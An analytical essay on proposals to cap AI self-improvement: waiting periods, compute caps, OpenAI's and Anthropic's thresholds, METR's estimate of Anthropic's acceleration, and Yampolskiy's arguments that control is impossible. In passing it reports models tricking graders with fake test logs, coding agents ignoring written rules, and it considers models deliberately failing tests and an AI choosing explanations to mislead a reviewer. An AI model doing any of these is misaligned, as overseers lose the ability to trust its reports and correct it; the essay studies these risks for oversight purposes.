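A cap on research as a whole would also slow the discovery of new multipliers, because researchers find them by running experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a cap. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15 percent could go to capability research. The rest could serve customers or support safety research. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research,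 so the cap would cut that share by about three quarters.

However, the amount of computing allowed under a percentage cap grows with the company's total. Once the company in the example had 4.3 times as much computing in total, the capped work could use as much as it did before the cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

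In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compared a cap on AI R&D computing power with a waiting period before deployment. They found the cap about as good or slightly better, but the difference was small enough that they recommend pushing for whichever is more feasible. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

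### A limit relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that we may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond our understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

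This caps results, while a wait or a compute ceiling caps inputs. Reece writes that Amodei cares more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman care more about how much smarter than people it gets. A wait doesn't limit how capable AI may eventually become, and a company under a ceiling on ability may still reach that ceiling as fast as it can.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that AI companies would agree on the thresholds among themselves, and that the first threshold should concern whether people can still oversee what models do. The proposal doesn't set a number, name anyone to verify compliance or include penalties.

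### Dates, chip counts and judgements

Each of these caps has one part that someone can check in a record and another that requires judgement. The theorems mostly concern the part that requires judgement.

| Cap | What a record can show | What needs judgement | Theorems that reach the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Days since training ended, and which jobs used the model | Whether the model advances the frontier, and whether a job is capability research | The gate theorem of Moser and colleagues for ability, and Rice's theorem if a job's effects decide what it is |
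| Restriction on use | Who sent a request, and its text | What the user wants the answer for | None for intentions, but Rice's theorem for what the requested code will do |
| Ceiling on training compute | Chips, electricity and operations | Which runs count towards one model, and whether other computing exists | None |
| Cap on research computing | The same, plus the company's total | Which computing counts as capability research | Rice's theorem, if sorting depends on what programs do |
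| Limit relative to people | Scores on finite tests | How scores relate to ability, and what people can still oversee | The gate theorem, once its standard is a ceiling |

No theorem prevents anyone from checking whether a 14-day limit has passed. The company must define when training ends, since it may go on adjusting a model for weeks, but it can do this by fixing a date in advance. An inspector could then get most of the necessary information from a log of every job that used the model.

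It is harder to tell whether a model advances the frontier, because the gate theorem rules out an automatic test that is always right, and a timed test underrates slow models.

A looser definition could also let a company get around the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied only to models at least 10 percent better than their predecessors, ten updates of 9 percent each would make the AI about 2.4 times better without any wait. The version that elifland and romeo describe prevents this. With a wait of X months, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old or no more capable than those it had X months ago, so each small update counts towards the total.

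A company can distinguish capability research from safety research by a project's purpose or by its effect. Purposes are easier to write down, but a team that wants to run safety experiments faster may produce a tool that speeds up all experiments. To judge by effect, someone has to predict whether the project's results will make a future model more capable. That is a prediction about what a program will do, so Rice's theorem applies.

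Mistakes on the cautious side do unusually little harm under a waiting period, though. If a sound gate wrongly rejects an update under a permanent ceiling, the company may lose the update for good, but a safety project wrongly classed as capability research under Anthropic's rule waits 14 days for the new model and can use the old one meanwhile. The company could avoid sorting projects altogether by barring the new model from doing any research for two weeks. People could still study the model during that time. A 90-day ban would do more harm, especially if safety teams needed the new model's help.

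Caution does more harm when a restriction applies to customers. Code that multiplies matrices faster could be used to forecast the weather or to train an AI model, so a filter that blocked every request for it would turn away many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Under the June policy, they wouldn't have known they were being restricted, so they would have had no reason to complain.

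To be cautious, auditors of a compute cap could also count every job as capability research unless the company shows otherwise. But the categories still overlap, as in Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, where the company also trains on 2 percent of its customer-serving work.

A cap with no fixed end brings back the problem of predicting harm. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, asked for such a cap in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). The piece backed a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. An agency would face the same problem if it extended Amodei's wait until a model was safe, but not if it added another 30 days.

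### Rivals outside the rule

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez writes that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Even if every company believed that slowing down was safer, none would want to go first. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model.

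Amodei's answer is a law that would bind every American company at or near the frontier, but not companies in China, which ChinaTalk estimates are about 6 to 7 months behind. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the later of his two milestones by 3.5 to 5 months. If American progress slowed by that much and Chinese companies kept their pace, the delay would use up at least half of the American lead.

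Chinese companies might not keep their pace if American progress slowed, because much of their own progress comes from following American companies closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that restrictions on computing or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also argues that slower American progress leaves Chinese companies with less to copy.

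Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases his reply on computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. That lead would leave some room even for Larsen and Dean's cap. If American companies spent 15 percent of their computing power on capability research and Chinese companies spent 64 percent, the Americans would still use about twice as much for it. But several competing American companies would share that amount, and Parrack also considers what happens if China pools its computing power while the United States can't, or if export controls on chips fail.

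These replies work for a delay of months, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He thinks this is far longer than any American lead would last, so it will require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

### Work that nobody sees

A company could also break the rule in secret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company observes the 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as capability research, but the article finds no commitment to log which jobs used the new model or to publish the log. It also objects that outsiders can't confirm the pretraining delay, because none of them had seen the original November date. The article does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because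 the company had already disclosed a delay in its share-offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The author runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one agent twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. He concludes that agents can disregard written rules, and that a binding limit requires code that blocks the action. Anthropic could apply this to its own staff by keeping the new model off its research systems until day 15 and letting an outsider inspect the access records.

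The evaluators in Amodei's plan would be the obvious people to inspect the access records. Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies aren't showing them everything an employee would see, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who only had to check the wait would need little of that information, because the access records would show when a job used the model without revealing what the job discovered.

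Verification between countries is harder. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wrote in the September essay that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends developing such technology. This technology would suit a compute ceiling better than a waiting period, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what each computing job is for. Enforcing a cap on one kind of research would still require access to the jobs themselves.

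### The power of the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea and objected that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches adds that a newcomer with a fraction of Anthropic's money would have to pay as much for tests, evaluators and waiting.

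Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they block a model, so that they can't act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still rather have a government make those judgements than have companies judge their own work.

How much power officials get depends on the cap. If the law sets a 60-day wait, officials don't choose its length. They gain power when they decide which models are at the frontier and whether to extend the wait, and Amodei's proposal gives the agency wide discretion over extensions. A legal maximum on the wait would limit that discretion, but it would also prevent the agency from holding back a model that needed more study.

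The wait also burdens newcomers less than Le Pogam's objection suggests. It applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so a company that is still catching up could use its new models at once, while the leader had to wait. But testing and evaluators cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.

Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They suggest that any measure should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, without penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. A voluntary wait does penalise cautious companies, because only those that adopt it are delayed.

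### Using AI and handing over to it

Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks much of this debate has the wrong target. He supports laws that keep people in control of AI development "in actual fact" and not just in name. But he opposes a ban on using AI to help build better AI, which he calls weak recursion, because the same abilities lead to new medicines and materials. AI companies also rely on AI to monitor their agents and study how models work, so a ban could make them less safe. Ball accepts that even weak recursion could make AI much more dangerous within a year or so, and he would respond with embedded evaluators, disclosure of incidents, strict cybersecurity and audits.

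Amodei and Ball agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Like Ball, Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between mundane uses and AI that builds its successors alone. His proposal isn't a ban, since companies could keep using older models for any research and could use new ones after the wait. Ball's argument about safety work is much weaker against a rule that exempts such work, though the exemption also gives companies the most room to cheat.

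They may still disagree about whether ordinary use needs slowing. Fist and Khan find it unclear how much automation has sped up AI progress so far. A shortage of computing power or diminishing returns could keep progress at its present rate even as AI does more of the work. A wait would then slow useful research when there was no runaway to prevent. If progress did accelerate sharply, the arithmetic of generations suggests that the wait would begin to matter when people most needed the time.

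Ball prefers a law against handing over control to AI. Such a law would avoid slowing ordinary work, but someone would have to judge whether people were really in charge, since a manager could comply on paper by approving every plan an AI proposed. The 14-day wait would apply to that manager's company however carefully he read the plans, but it would also delay an engineer who only wanted the new model to fix a bug in the training code.

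## Caps triggered by measured capability

A waiting period delays research even if AI is doing little to speed it up. A company could instead set a threshold in advance and act only once its measurements show that AI has crossed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such thresholds for self-improvement, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold.

### The wording of the two thresholds

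OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards it requires to what the company's models can do. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the self-improvement threshold from version 2. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches that level by "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" (four weeks, for example) and doing so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard.

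Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes at length, sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought "at baseline". The baseline accounts for both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

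Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to watch for security threats and for misconduct by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and progress reports that outsiders review. None of these measures limits how fast its models improve, so Anthropic's threshold mainly triggers closer scrutiny, whereas OpenAI's is a cap. Anthropic's policy makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

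### How much progress the delay allows

A company that waits for several months of evidence lets the faster progress continue in the meantime. The amount of normal progress that passes is the pace multiplied by the time:

| Pace | Time before the company acts | Normal progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal | 3 months | 15 months |
| 5 times normal | 6 months | 30 months |
| 2 times normal | 6 months | 12 months |
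| 2 times normal | 12 months | 24 months |

Six months is enough time for six generational improvements at four weeks each. According to the forum post, the delay in OpenAI's rule amounts to roughly three years of progress, slightly more than the 30 months in the table.

Both figures are calculated as if the pace jumped overnight from normal to five times normal. If it rose steadily over a year instead, it would average three times normal, and that year would bring 36 months' worth of normal progress before the six months began. The total would be 66 months' worth, or five and a half years.

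A shorter wait would reduce the delay but give the company less evidence that the change was real. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this tradeoff by letting the company act on an expected doubling. In its stock-market filing, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence about acceleration comes from lagging indicators. Test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over.

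### Objections to OpenAI's threshold

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects both to the delay and to OpenAI judging for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement. The post also criticises the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor is less cautious. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude, by its own assessment, that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

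The post's other main objection is that nobody could show that OpenAI had crossed the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare progress between releases, or say how many months "several" means. It also gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied. One commenter would rather stop AI development now, because each new model makes a later pause harder. The post's author agrees that stopping now would be ideal but thinks a limit that takes effect later is politically easier to accept.

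Instead, the post suggests halting when a model's time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. A time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, which is about six doublings longer. At the post's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, a model would reach two months in the second half of 2027.

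This rule is much clearer than OpenAI's, but enforcing it would require tasks that take people about two months. METR paid developers $150 an hour in a different study. At that rate, timing one person on one such task would cost about $51,000.

### Anthropic's changing answers

Anthropic's assessment changed several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less confident. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor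 exceeded two.

METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

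In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October, it still hadn't declared the threshold met, and it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

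Eight days later Anthropic filed another version, stating that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

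### How METR arrived at "about twice"

Between those two filings, on 5 November, METR published its own estimate. Its staff had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, but they didn't try the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

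The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an estimate of 1.7 without the newest models. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not METR's choices in the analysis. Brinsa reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's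 earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

Overall, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI contributed that share of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure, or about 0.7, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. But one researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus.

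### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other companies accelerate. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capability and safety work, the split that Larsen and Dean's compute cap would limit.

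Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show rivals how to go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding forecasts from a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy.

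METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Readings of the estimate

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

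There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If it was, a later return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

In May, Todd suspected in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an apparent jump came from a single model trained with an unusually large amount of compute. METR's later data partly address this, since they include several newer models and METR ruled out compute growth as the cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models arrived in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain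 a further doubling. But they show that a new technique can speed up progress without AI doing the research.

Estimates from inside the company vary even more. In informal polls on Slack, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. Kwa (2026) inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic's policy rightly distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run.

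### Why measurement has become harder

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

One cause is a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder reported that the Opus 4.5 measurement used only 14 samples, and METR considered the upper limit of more than 20 hours probably noise. If a model solves 7 of 14 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 23 to 77 percent. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly five hours at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

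Other tests have become too easy. Commenters on wunan's forum page noted that, by Anthropic's own account, all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly everything. A saturated test can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds it. Saturation also makes the choice of scale more important. Going from 50 to 55 percent and going from 90 to 95 are both gains of five percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of success by 1.2 and the second by 2.1. If recent models are near the top of a test, a scale that uses odds will show more acceleration than one that uses points.

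Scores also depend on how evaluators count cheating, such as the fake test logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Suppose last year's model solved 30 of 100 tasks honestly, and this year's model solves 40 honestly and tricks the grader on another 20. If evaluators count the cheating as failure, this year's score is 40 percent, a gain of 10 points. If they discard those 20 tasks, the score is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent, a gain of 20 points. If they don't notice the cheating, the score is 60 percent, a gain of 30 points.

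AI's contribution is also getting harder to measure by comparing people who use it with people who don't. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were declining to join such a study because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speedup too low.

### What a perfect checker would leave unsolved

Rice's theorem covers the question of whether a model can do research better than any person, once that ability is precisely defined. But it doesn't apply to the pace at which a company's models improve, because that pace isn't a property of any program. It depends on a series of models, the company's staff and chips, and how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

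Undecidability has little to do with the dispute. If METR had a checker that could determine exactly what any model would do on any task, which the theorem rules out, METR could remove the noise from test runs and expose a model that failed on purpose. But it would still have to choose the tasks, decide how much harder one is than another, pick the baseline period and estimate what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 would be just as wide, because it came from assumptions about difficulty.

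The theorems would matter more if a model hid its abilities or solved tasks only after the time limit. Nobody has reported that either caused the disagreement over Anthropic's pace.

Ordinary fixes would reduce most of these problems. OpenAI could define its threshold by naming an index, a baseline and a number of months. METR could commission more long tasks if someone paid for them, although models may master new tasks faster than people can write them. Estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI is harder, because nobody can rerun the year without it.

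The companies' incentives are also a problem. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic declared its threshold met days before its shares began trading, but the declaration didn't oblige it to slow down. OpenAI has promised to halt at its threshold, so it would have a much stronger reason to read ambiguous data as falling short. That makes an outside judge more important for OpenAI's threshold than for Anthropic's.

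A company can also decide in advance what to do when the data are ambiguous, as when the threshold is 2 and the estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It could act when the top of the interval passes the threshold, when the central estimate does, or only when the bottom does. Acting on the top causes more false alarms, which are tolerable if the response is extra monitoring or a 14-day wait but disruptive if it is a halt. A company could therefore start with the milder measures when the top reaches 2, and halt only when the central estimate does.

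At Anthropic, the least burdensome measures would have started by mid-July, when the private figures implied 1.97 and any reasonable interval around that estimate would have included 2. Anthropic declared the threshold met almost four months later. Progress was running at about twice the normal pace, so the delay covered what would normally be nearly eight months of progress.

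## Whether a limit theorem shows that a particular scheme fails

The theorems had little bearing on the dispute over Anthropic's pace, but some researchers think that together they settle whether people can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people never can, whatever scheme they use. If he is right, any cap that relies on controlling such an AI will eventually fail, and there is little point in examining caps one at a time.

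### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers only what he takes to be the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier systems. Even if nobody can control the hardest case, people may still be able to control easier ones, and he accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. A cap on self-improvement is meant to keep a system among the easier cases. Yampolskiy allows for this, since he thinks people could trade some capability for some control and still have a useful system that poses limited risk.

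He distinguishes four kinds of control. An earlier version of the paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
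- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy offers a proof that explicit control is impossible, in which someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. Therefore, no AI can obey every order.

His argument against delegated control is different. An AI with delegated control might act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but he objects that those wiser people wouldn't be us, so the AI would overrule the people who exist. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

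The proof about explicit control is valid, but a company that wants to stop a model only needs it to obey one order, "stop", and that order isn't paradoxical.

### Results from thirteen fields

Most of Yampolskiy's paper collects results from other fields, including control theory and astronomy. For example, Arrow's theorem in economics shows that no method of combining people's rankings into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The physicist David Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. Yampolskiy reasons that controlling AI requires solving several problems like these, so control is impossible if any of them is unsolvable.

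A limit theorem shows that a particular scheme fails only if the scheme requires solving the version of the problem that the theorem proves unsolvable. Arrow's theorem matters for an AI that must act on everybody's preferences at once, but a 14-day wait doesn't require combining those preferences into one ranking. Wolpert ruled out mutual control, but a company doesn't need that, because it wants to control its model without the model controlling the company.

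Yampolskiy also agrees in theory that engineers can design predictable programs, as CSER argued in its objection to the containment proof, but he doubts that this will happen. He notes that a large machine-learning conference may have 10,000 attendees, of whom 100 go to the safety workshop. Even if those 100 are ten times as productive as the rest, they do about 9 percent of the work (1,000 of 10,900 units). He infers a 91 percent chance that the first human-level AI will be "arbitrary", in which case Rice's theorem would apply.

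Conference attendance is a poor guide to what a few large companies will build. The bigger problem is that the argument changes the meaning of "arbitrary". Rice's theorem is about a checker that has to handle every program. An AI built by people who ignored safety is still one particular program, and their carelessness doesn't make it undecidable whether that program is harmful. Their carelessness is a good reason to worry, because it makes the program more likely to be harmful and harder to analyse, but that reason doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

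### Five classes of theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort more than forty results into five classes:

| Class | The difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No program or formal system can settle every question of some kind | Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem, the containment proof |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Nobody can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without assumptions about how it plans |
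| Induction | Many rules fit the same limited experience | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | No option has every desirable property | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | A solution exists but takes too much time or memory | Working out the ethical consequences of every choice |

The classes need different remedies. A time limit restored the guarantee for Moser and colleagues because their theorem belongs to the first class, but it would not help with indistinguishability. A strong model that deliberately fails a test may give the same answers as a weak one, and repeating the test won't distinguish them. The company needs other evidence, such as a record of how the model was working when it failed.

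One of the survey's new theorems concerns an AI that explains its decisions to a reviewer. Unless the reviewer sees the full record of the computation or something equivalent, several explanations will fit the same decision. The AI can choose one that makes a harmful decision look harmless, and the better it can predict the reviewer, the more it gains from doing so. Brcic and Yampolskiy give only a sketch of a proof. Still, the result is directly relevant to a company that approves updates after reading the AI's own summaries. The company would do better to inspect the code and logs.

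The survey is more cautious than Yampolskiy's own paper. It warns that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. It describes the "Disobey!" proof as covering only "degenerate conditions" and notes that the same proof applies to people, including a person trying to control himself. It leaves open whether the other three kinds of control are possible.

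It also notes that the good regulator theorem is about optimal regulators, not adequate ones. Yampolskiy's paper nevertheless cites Ashby's work as showing that people must be able to model a superintelligence to control it. *The Verification Gap*, a forum post, goes further and cites the theorem for the claim that safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. The example of the cooler with four settings disproves that claim.

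Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that a 100 percent guarantee of safety is impossible but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They don't say how high the probability should be.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy says that anyone who claims control is possible must prove it, ideally by constructing a working method. He considers the lack of such a proof significant. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible, just as Goldbach's conjecture isn't false merely because nobody has proved it.

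Yampolskiy's paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the burden of proof on those who call safe AI impossible, because their claim covers every design that anyone will ever think of and a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguished between a proof of impossibility from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants to establish the first, but some of his evidence, such as the lack of a working prototype, supports only the second.

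In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argued that designers can construct provably aligned systems, but have so far shown how to do this for halting but not for harmlessness.

Someone who claims that no scheme can work must rule out all of them, and a company that claims its scheme works must give evidence for that scheme. In practice, the company should bear more of the burden of proof because it wants to run the AI. A drug maker likewise has to show that a new drug is safe enough, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

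Yampolskiy rejects "safe enough" because he thinks anything short of 100 percent safety is insufficient when human survival is at stake. But the alternatives he suggests don't reach 100 percent either. He wants people to consider moratoriums and partial bans, which somebody could break, and to explore using many narrow AI systems instead of one general one. He also writes that we can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", which is a reason to compare imperfect schemes rather than dismiss them all.

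### No scheme, no failure and no date

A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's LessWrong summary of Yampolskiy's paper agreed that controlling a superintelligence would be very hard but said the arguments proved nothing about impossibility. The commenter wrote that the summary considered two extreme kinds of control and dismissed everything between them without support. Linda Linsefors, who also sent feedback, thought the summary picked some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the most important one, the survey of other fields.

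In another thread, *Is AI Alignment Impossible*, one commenter thought that Yampolskiy's versions of control might be impossible even if people could build AI that made the future much better. Another answered that nobody could guarantee that an AI with unlimited self-improvement would stay aligned. Both could be right, because a good outcome doesn't require a guarantee.

A more general objection applies even to the theorems that Linsefors thought the summary undersold. Suppose one company tests every update for months and rejects anything doubtful, while another decides by tossing a coin. Rice's theorem applies equally to both methods, since neither is right about every possible program. It therefore gives no reason to distrust the careful method in particular. Someone who knew only the theorem couldn't predict which method would fail first, how it would fail, or when, if ever.

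Yampolskiy predicts that every future safety mechanism will "eventually fail in some way". The prediction has no date, so it is hard to test and of little use for planning. Suppose a cap has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. The chance that it lasts 5,000 years is less than 1 percent, so his prediction would almost certainly come true. But the chance that it lasts five years is 99.5 percent, which may be enough if the cap is only needed for five years.

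### Two replies to the objection

One reply is that a theorem can refute a particular scheme if the scheme claims to do what the theorem rules out. Suppose a company claims that its automatic reviewer handles every program, always reaches a verdict, never accepts a harmful update and never rejects a harmless one. A buyer can reject this claim without examining the product, just as an engineer can reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty part. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby compared his own law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to say what can't be done but proved valuable to engineers.

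This reply is correct, but it applies to few real caps. Anthropic doesn't claim that its 14-day wait will identify every harmful model. The reviewer's seller could also avoid the theorem by admitting that the product sometimes rejects harmless updates.

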